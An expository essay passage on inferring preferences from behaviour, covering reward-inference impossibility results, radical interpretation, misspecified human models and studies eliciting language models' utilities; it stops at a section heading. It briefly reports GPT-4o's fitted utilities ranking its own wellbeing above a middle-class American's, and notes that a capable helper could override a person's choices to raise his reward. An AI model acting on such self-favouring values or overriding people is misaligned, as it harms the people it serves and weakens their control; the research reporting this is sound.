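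A reader's comment on the essay gives a more worrying example. We might conclude that a man who drinks coffee every morning is dependent on it and doesn't really want it. But because people who try heroin tend to keep taking it, we might also conclude that everyone wants heroin and that people who haven't tried it are making a mistake. Each conclusion can be paired with a model of human error so that the two together fit the behaviour perfectly.

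### How much an observer can lose

Suppose a helper must act for Hugh without knowing which reward is right. Here, Reg(π, R) is the regret of a policy π under a reward R, measured against the best policy for R.

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and co-authors proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. For every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

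Whatever the helper does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The proof uses reversed rewards again. Let M be the worst possible regret, and suppose it occurs with a policy π′ and a reward R. Under R, the value of the helper's policy lies between the values of π′ and the best policy. If R is the true reward, the helper's regret is the gap in value between its policy and the best one. If −R is the true reward, π′ is better than the helper's policy by the gap between those two, so the helper's regret is at least that large. The two gaps add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

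Suppose that, of cake and apples, one is worth 1 to Hugh and the other −1, but we don't know which. A helper who always serves the same food may lose 2 compared with serving the one Hugh prefers. A helper who tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever he prefers. This is half the worst-case loss, as the bound requires, and the helper can achieve it without observing Hugh at all.

The bound assumes that observation has ruled out no reward between −1 and 1, so the opposite of every candidate is also still possible. It is a worst-case bound and gives no reason to expect such a large loss in practice. Anyone who can rule out that Hugh wants to be ill may be able to do much better.

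*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for an observer who has only an archive of past behaviour. If two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified assumptions could distinguish the worlds. But Hugh's statements are reliable evidence about his goals only if we know something about how his goals affect what he says.

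### Doing better than the person

We need to separate Hugh's goals from his mistakes only if we want to do better than he does. If we just want to imitate him, we can copy his policy perfectly, including eating cake at four, without knowing why he does it.

In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a plan for building AI systems that serve their users by watching what people do, inferring what they want and helping them get it. He set aside every practical obstacle and called the remaining problem the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

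A perfectly accurate model of an agent reproduces the agent's mistakes, so improving accuracy can take us only as far as imitation. To go beyond imitation, we need a model of the agent's errors to decide which parts of its behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano concludes that this error model is "the main affair". We can't use more data to check whether we have separated goals from errors correctly, because every way of separating them gives the same predictions.

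Christiano thinks the usual models of random error are adequate in narrow domains where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The most principled account of what the brain as a whole is optimising might be reproductive success, but a person probably wouldn't want a helper to pursue that on their behalf.

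This doesn't prove that the problem has no solution. Christiano thinks cognitive science might solve it, but that we would more likely learn that the question was badly defined.

Even a helper that correctly separated Hugh's goals from his mistakes could have a troubling reason to override him. If his choices fall short of what he wants, a sufficiently capable helper would increase his reward by taking those choices away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann point this out in an appendix and admit that their framework cannot represent a person's interest in deciding for themselves.

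### The assumptions people share

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Hugh's colleagues readily called him a weak-willed dieter. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so the colleagues must be using assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which goals a person is likely to have.

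For example, we may assume that people's calm decisions reflect their goals better than decisions they make with cake in front of them. If Hugh asks his colleagues on Monday to hide Tuesday's cake, this assumption suggests that he wants to avoid cake and that eating it would be a mistake. Someone who thought that people are most honest when they are hungry would conclude from the same request that he wants the cake and that asking them to hide it was the mistake. Agreement between observers is evidence that they share an assumption, but that assumption could be wrong.

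A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* argued that we need only a few obvious assumptions. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, so any reward on which stabbing oneself would have been better must be wrong. Enough tests like this should leave only acceptable rewards. Armstrong agreed that it is easy to exclude particular rewards, including all the degenerate ones above, but replied that a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. Excluding them all might require so much added information that we had in effect written the right answer by hand. The two never settled this, and it seems to be a question for experiment. The sandwich test also relies on the assumption that people who don't stab themselves are not making a mistake.

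We can see what an assumption contributes in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies how people compare pairs of options. It allows a choice to depend on the reward of each option, on how much attention the person pays, and on a default that favours one option regardless of its reward:

log-odds of choosing i over j = β × (vᵢ − vⱼ) + η,

where v is the reward, β the attention and η the default. Suppose someone takes cake instead of an apple on nine afternoons in ten, so the log-odds are about 2.2. With β = 1, cake may be better by 2.2 with no default. But the apple may also be better by 3, if there is a default of 5.2 in favour of cake. Any reward at all will fit if we choose the defaults to match, and neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same kind can change this. If we assume that there are no defaults, we learn that cake is the better option for this person,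 but not by how much, because we still don't know β.

The same pattern appears with people who are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners assumed only to have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. We can infer such a learner's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. If we assume that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, we can estimate the whole reward, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state. This stronger assumption lets us infer more, but it is more likely to be false. How far it can be from the truth before the inferred reward becomes misleading is a separate question.

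### Looking inside the agent

The theorems treat an agent as a policy, so they don't cover evidence about how the agent produces its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. The cards make this unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

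She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have judged his hand from his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. We could tell which one she has if we could read the procedure she follows. With the first reward, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. With the second, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* a half.

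This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent. The example labels one quantity as the chance of winning. Brain activity has no such labels, so we would also have to interpret it to decide that some pattern represents that chance.

Even knowing an agent's whole procedure does not always settle what its goals are. Armstrong describes a very simple agent that repeatedly presses the first of two buttons. Whenever an outside observer presses a third button, the agent switches to the other of its two buttons. Its program does nothing else. We could say that the agent wants to press the first button and the observer overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would, that it always wanted to press the second and the observer frees it from a constraint, or that the observer changes what it wants. Nothing in the program decides between these interpretations, and so simple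 an agent may not have a true goal. People and AI systems have much more internal structure to examine.

### The principle of charity

Mistaken beliefs add a further unknown. Rawat and Rust cite a series of proofs by economists that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's reward, beliefs and discount factor together. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people who learn by trial which option pays most often but misread some of the results. Suppose a woman notices 90 per cent of successes and mistakes 30 per cent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to her to succeed 60 per cent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. An observer who doesn't know the real rate can't distinguish her from someone who reads every result correctly and has an option that does succeed 60 per cent of the time.

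Philosophers of language had met a similar problem decades earlier. If Hugh says "this cake is slimming", he may have a false belief about cake, or he may use "slimming" to mean something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how the American philosopher imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or beliefs. The interpreter can't work out what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compared this problem to decision theory, where a choice between bets depends on both probabilities and utilities.

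Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are coherent and mostly true. If the speaker makes a certain sound whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter supposes that the sound has to do with rabbits, tests this against other remarks and revises it if necessary. Any interpretation may be wrong, but Davidson held that nobody can interpret a speaker without the principle. It works like a normative assumption, since the interpreter does not infer it from the evidence.

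Some ambiguity remains even then, and not all of it is harmless. Davidson thought it was like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is true of the scale and zero point of a utility function. But a helper who accepted the reversed explanation of the dieter's behaviour would buy more cake.

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) extended the problem to desires. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how these facts determine what he believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's six principles bear on Hugh. The principle of rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of charity requires that Karl believe and desire roughly what we would in his place. Karl's life may have given him different evidence and training, so he can be wrong about things we know, and he can have learned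 to like raw eel.

By these standards, the degenerate explanations of Hugh fail. The reflex gives him no reasons for anything he does, the greedy minimiser gives him reasons against all of it, and the reversed dieter has a basic desire that hardly anyone shares. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, Lewis thought that such principles are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire". On that view, someone who says that Hugh wants to be ill and keeps failing is no longer using the word "desire" in its ordinary sense, and so isn't offering a rival theory of his desires. If anyone proved that two very different interpretations both satisfied every known principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

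This may rule out the strangest explanations, but it doesn't settle the original question about Hugh. Charity suggests that he wants to be healthy, as most of us do, while rationalisation suggests that he wants cake, since that is what he eats. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles, several compromises may be equally good, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. Hugh's desires may be indeterminate in the same way.

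Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that the principles are enough even for a perfectly rational agent. Lewis and Davidson relied on a theorem that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. But in general these preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. A product of 2, for instance, could come from a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 10, or from 0.25 and 8, so an interpreter often can't tell which of two propositions a person thinks more likely. Other theorems give a unique answer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that they either demand more consistency than real people have or require information that physical facts alone can't provide.

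They also object that different people find different interpretations charitable, because each starts from their own beliefs and desires. A dietician and a pastry cook could both try to see Hugh as reasonable and still disagree about whether he makes a mistake at four o'clock.

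## How wrong may the model of the agent be?

Nobody knows exactly how people turn their wishes into actions, so the behavioural model is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that Orsini and co-authors found observable differences between data from people and data generated by the standard models. A rough model of Hugh's weakness for cake could still be good enough to judge what he wants, as long as small errors in the model lead to small errors in the conclusion. Whether they do depends on the kind of error and on what we want to learn.

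### What robustness means

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose true reward is R and which acts according to one behavioural model, g, while the observer assumes another, f. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R̂ that would explain it:

f(R̂) = g(R).

The assumed model is robust to this error if every such R̂ is close enough to R, whatever R is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The stricter one requires R̂ and R to give the same ranking of all policies, and the weaker one requires only that they have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate also require that f could explain anything the agent might do, since otherwise the equation may have no solution.

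| Assumed model | Right policy ordering | Right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Not even if the model is right, except in trivial cases | Only if the model is exactly right and the agent takes every optimal action |
| Boltzmann-rational | If only the temperature is wrong | If the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Causal entropy | If only the weight on entropy is wrong | No simple condition known |

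An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal concludes that the actions it takes are the best ones and that all others are worse. Even one suboptimal action makes this conclusion false.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality takes the most frequent action to be the best. This is correct for any agent that takes its best actions most often, however its mistakes are distributed. But to rank the other policies, the observer also needs the relative sizes of the losses, and its estimates of these depend on the exact noise curve it assumes. A wrong temperature multiplies every loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking, provided the agent is equally noisy in every state. If a cat is more careless in one room than in another, the observer will underestimate the losses from its mistakes in the first room relative to those in the second. Noise can also change with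 practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies learners whose policy approaches a Boltzmann-rational one over time.

Even the weaker standard excludes some plausible agents. The causal-entropy driver from an earlier section took a shared road 64 per cent of the time, although both routes along it were 0.1 worse than the alternative. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality with a temperature of 1 would conclude that the shared road was about 0.6 better.

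### A bias that looks like a preference

Suppose cake gives Hugh 6 points of pleasure at once and takes away 10 the next day, while an apple is worth 0. In total, cake is worse than the apple by 4. But Hugh discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t days away by 1 + t. Cake is therefore worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 to him at four o'clock, and with a noise parameter of 1 he eats it on 73% of days.

An observer who assumes that Hugh gives both days equal weight, and makes only random mistakes, will read this as log-odds of 1. The observer concludes that cake's utility for Hugh is 1 higher than an apple's, when it is 4 lower, and counts the 27 apples as mistakes.

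More observations only make the observer more confident that cake is better. Under the observer's model, a record of 73 cakes in 100 days is e⁴⁶ times as likely if cake is better by 1 as it is if cake is worse by 1. Hugh takes the worse action most often, so he falls outside the class of agents for which the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies.

Calling this a reversal assumes that the undiscounted total measures what Hugh really wants. Someone who thinks his wishes at four o'clock should count for more could disagree. But the observer here has failed to notice the bias, rather than taken that position.

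### Small errors with large effects

In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that an observer with nearly the right discount factor and transition probabilities would infer a reward with optimal policies similar to those of the true reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the error with the STARC distance and found that there is no such guarantee. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

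Suppose a driver can go straight to work, for a reward of 0, or stop at a café first, for a reward of 1. Another reward function gives 191 for arriving at the café and −200 for leaving it one step later. Under this second reward, the stop is also worth 191 − 190 = 1 at a discount factor of 0.95, but it is worth 191 − 192 = −1 at 0.96. If the driver's discount factor is 0.96 but we assume 0.95, seeing the driver stop doesn't let us rule out the second reward. A machine that used that reward with the driver's real discount factor would avoid the café.

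As with the cat's shaped reward, the large numbers cancel only at the assumed discount factor, and larger numbers would magnify even the smallest error in that factor. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, an observer who mistakes one for the other has no guarantee of inferring a reward within a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which is about what a random guess would achieve. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy agents, provided their actions affect what happens next. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so this kind of error is likely.

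They prove the same result for wrong transition probabilities, because rewards that have the same average under the assumed probabilities, like those for the cat's cupboard door, can have different averages under the real ones.

Small differences in the policy can be just as harmful. Suppose one cat prefers room 2 by 0.01 and another prefers room 1 by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first goes to room 2 on 50.25 per cent of steps and the second on 49.75 per cent. Their behaviour is almost the same, but they rank all policies in opposite orders, so a tiny deviation from the model or a small sampling error can make us mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't remove it, because shaping terms can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

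Behaviour doesn't separate the size of a preference from the temperature, so the two cats may seem almost indifferent when they are actually careless about something that matters to them. Misreading them could therefore be harmful.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result. It identifies assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and supports this with tests on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the paper measures error by the straight-line distance between rewards. By that measure, the two almost indifferent cats have nearly the same reward. Skalse and Abate also object that the result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare, and that many of the theorems rely on a technical condition whose plausibility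 the paper doesn't examine.

The negative theorems concern the worst case, and some knowledge of the reward can weaken their conclusions. For example, if we knew that only one particular step carried any reward, a wrong discount factor would not affect which policies were optimal. But such a restriction helps only if the agent's true reward satisfies it.

### Biased agents can reveal more

Researchers have mostly used simulated biased agents to find out how much misspecification matters in less extreme cases, because with real people they could not choose the bias or check the inferred reward against a known answer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) altered the equation that a rational agent uses to compute values, producing eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness.

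They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and gave the observer 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the agent's bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimism at its best setting was the most informative. Many other settings of the biases, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

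Hugh's choices show how a bias can help. Suppose that we also ask him each day to order for the next afternoon. The pleasure of the cake is then one day away and its cost two days away, so cake is worth 6/2 − 10/3 = −1/3 to him and he orders it about 42 per cent of the time. If c is the pleasure and d the later cost, his two rates of choice give

c − d/2 = 1 and c/2 − d/3 = −1/3.

The solution is c = 6 and d = 10. If Hugh gave every day equal weight, he would choose cake about 2 per cent of the time on both occasions. We could then infer that cake was worse by 4, but not how much he enjoyed it or how bad its later effects were.

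Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulator. A car had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to decide which of four reward functions its driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes overtook by going off the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. The observer began by giving the true reward a probability of 25 per cent. This typically rose to about 50 per cent after the observer watched a driver who planned three steps ahead, but stayed at 25 per cent when the driver planned seven. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

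But when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it could not see a more distant one. The observer took this as evidence that the distant reward was not much larger.

The model did not have to be perfect, however. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This is consistent with the theorem about discount factors, which allows any reward function, whereas this observer had only 64 to consider.

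### Learning the bias from data

If we don't know an agent's bias, we might try to learn it. We can't separate goals from mistakes using behaviour alone, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal.

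"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" describes training a neural network to predict an agent's policy from a map and a reward function. To infer a reward, the researchers held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one. The simulated agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. One method used 7,000 policies with known rewards to learn the agent's bias, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The other method, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

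Shah and colleagues tested six kinds of agent, one optimal and five biased, each with and without random noise. The table averages their results. Each result is the return from acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return.

| Observer's model of the agent | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with exact planning | 96 | 48 |
| Optimal, with a neural network | 87 | 47 |
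| Boltzmann-rational, with a neural network | 75 | 85 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal agent | 87 | 86 |

Learning the bias was the safer choice for an observer who didn't know whether the agent was noisy. But for agents without noise, an exact planner that assumed optimality did better than either learned model, even though five of the six agents were biased. The network's approximation errors did more harm than the wrong assumption. An agent in these grids reveals the best square by reaching it, whatever route it takes, and many biases therefore do little harm. Noise was much worse for the exact planner, whose score fell from 98 to 9 per cent when an otherwise optimal agent made Boltzmann-distributed mistakes.

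Shah and colleagues also tried the second method without starting from an optimal agent. This version best predicted what agents would do in new grids. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from optimality. But it inferred the agent's goals worst, and planning with its inferred rewards earned less than 3 per cent of the possible return. Anyone choosing a model by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen this one.

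### Options and beliefs

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they haven't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

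Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot's model of the person included, then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with a correct model of the person's options. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change the robot's behaviour.

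Some mistakes were much more serious. When the robot's list included all the person's options plus a better route that the person did not have, the average regret was 0.23. When the list also left out some of the person's options, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst case was nearly 25. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad route and included several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice therefore looked like the worst one available, and the robot inferred that they wanted a long route through lava.

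Errors of this kind don't always do harm on average. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the real list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, because a longer list is less likely to make a person's choice look like the worst one. In another of their grids, though, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

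False beliefs and temptation can occur together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise at the same time. In the paper's example, people walk through a town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One person sets out for the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. Another expects the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. But if the noodle shop is closed, the second person may instead have been heading there, believing it was open.

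Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by the same person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as noise.

When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, but with a margin of error of 7 points, it doesn't show that most would agree with the model. In another experiment, 120 participants had seen earlier visits to the café and knew that the walker had accurate beliefs. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the first person's route, and avoiding temptation as the best for the second's. Participants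 without this information more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other.

These experiments measure how well the model agrees with human judges, who had no way to know what the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues call for other standards for evaluating such algorithms.

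## What do the choices of language models reveal about their values?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in some ways ideal subjects for this kind of research. An experimenter can put thousands of questions to a model, control every word, and start afresh each time so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Nobody could do that with Hugh. But researchers still have to pick a behavioural model to infer a language model's values from its choices.

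People who say that a language model has a utility function may mean only that its choices are consistent with one another, that a utility fitted to some of its choices predicts others, or that the model pursues this utility when it acts, for example when it writes code or spends a user's money. The first two can be true without the third, just as a person can answer a long questionnaire about charity consistently and predictably but never donate.

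### Twenty answers for each pair

The most direct attempt to infer a language model's utility from its choices is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter.

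To get from answers to utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the utility on any occasion is a random draw from the corresponding bell curve, and the model picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

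where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility or had so far appeared in few comparisons. They then adjusted the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities were close to the observed ones.

### How consistent and predictable the choices are

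Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle among three outcomes, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. It would be 25 per cent if every choice were a coin toss. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of preferences between pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Across 23 models, predictions were generally more accurate for those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correlation of 0.76.

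Later models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent. This is a mild test of prediction, because the new questions put the same outcomes in new pairs and used the same wording.

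Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities behave as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. They included lotteries among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap was smaller for more capable models, including when the question described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to work out the probabilities.

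Another test used 20 short stories, each with two possible starts and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion, with a 70 per cent chance of getting it, or doesn't, with a 20 per cent chance. If the model values hard work only for its results, its utility for each start should equal the average utility of the endings, weighted by their probabilities after that start. More capable models came closer to this. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted absurd probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, which suggests that the models' own expectations about how the world works affected their answers.

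### Where the sizes come from

As with the cat's mistakes, we infer the sizes of the differences in utility from how often the model gives each answer, and they depend on the noise curve we assume. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a coffee mug in 16 of 20 answers. If both utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the kayak's mean must be about 1.2 higher. If both have a standard deviation of 2, it must be about 2.4 higher. Comparisons with other outcomes help us estimate the standard deviations relative to one another, but we can still double every mean and standard deviation without changing any prediction.

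Frequencies are most informative when a model's answers vary, and those of capable models seldom do. On average, GPT-4o gave its more common answer to a question 90 per cent of the time, so it must have been nearly unanimous on many pairs. An outcome that wins 90 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 12 per cent chance of winning all 20 comparisons. If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, such a clean sweep could easily come from a utility gap of 1.8, or from one many times larger. To measure the gap between a kayak and a large fall in world poverty, the fit has to use comparisons with outcomes that lie between them.

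The lotteries provide a check on this, as they did for Ruth. When a lottery's utility matches the average utility of its prizes, that is evidence for the sizes that does not come from the noise curve alone. The first version of *Utility Engineering* describes utility as unique up to scale and zero point, while the NeurIPS version describes it as unique up to any increasing transformation. The first description is right for preferences over lotteries, and the second is right for a ranking of outcomes.

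### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed result concerns the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of people from different countries whom someone saves from terminal illness. For each country they fitted a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people. They then calculated how many people from one country have the same utility as one person from another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives from the United States were worth one from Japan. Lives in the United States also ranked well below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. In a related experiment, GPT-4o's utilities put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

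If two countries have the same a, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

exp( (b for Japan − b for the United States) / a ).

An exchange rate of 10 therefore means that the difference between the countries affects the model's choices as much as a tenfold difference in the number of people saved. This can happen because nationality has a large effect on the choices or because the number of people has only a weak effect, in which case *a* is small. The exponential also magnifies errors. If the true difference in *b* were half the estimate, the rate would be about 3.2 instead of 10.

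Critics soon objected to the statement that GPT-4o "is willing to trade" American lives for Japanese ones. Most readers would take this to mean that the model would recommend such a trade in a war, or weight lives this way when comparing charities, but nobody had tested it in either situation. Researchers had only asked it which of two observations it would prefer. One critic pointed out that this is like asking which piece of news is better. If we hear that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria, that is good news. If we hear the same about someone in the United States, we may also wonder whether malaria is spreading there, so we can prefer the first report without valuing Nigerians more.

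The same critic reran the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but spelled out in each option who would be saved and who would die. The differences between nationalities and between religions became much smaller.

Mazeika replied that the team had meant the question to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that a different wording describes different states. Terminal illness, unlike malaria, also occurs everywhere, so learning of a case in one country implies little else. Mazeika added that values matter even when they lead to no action, just as we would worry about a person who said they hated people from some country. But Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

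The point about terminal illness weakens the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the gaps shrank when the options spelled out who would die. The version that makes the consequences explicit is better evidence of what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on its answer. The paper lists a related limitation, which is that each model supplies its own baseline. A model that believed cancer had already been cured might therefore assign little utility to the news of a cure.

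### When the model may decline to choose

A model forced to choose between two outcomes can't say that it is indifferent. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a tie, and this made the fitted utilities predict much better across a wide range of models. This is good evidence that a model's tendency to favour one letter is separate from its ranking of the outcomes.

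In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs from the 11 countries in the exchange-rate experiment. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

They conclude that the ranking of countries comes largely from how the question is asked. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to give the approved answer when one is available, and a forced choice may reveal the preference behind it. Mazeika and colleagues hold something like this view, since they note that the model may deny valuing countries differently if asked outright. The answers alone can't settle the question, just as Hugh's statements about dieting couldn't settle what he wanted. We would have to know whether "No preference"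 is sincere or just polite. The format closer to the situation we care about is more useful for predicting what the model will do. That is the five-point scale if an assistant can treat two patients equally, and the four-point scale if it must put them in order.

Khan and colleagues found that other changes of format mattered. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, models compared cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as long-term or short-term thinking. When the models were asked for reasons before giving a rating, their average rating for long-term versus short-term thinking moved by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to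 1.

By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or placed the questions inside long records of programming work. Differences in method partly reconcile these results with those of Khan and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which cancels any preference for the first option, and did not test adding a neutral answer. They also compared whole sets of utilities, whereas Khan and colleagues measured how far the answers to single questions moved. A correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even when similar outcomes change order, and the exchange rates depend on similar outcomes.

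### Adding a little more of a good thing

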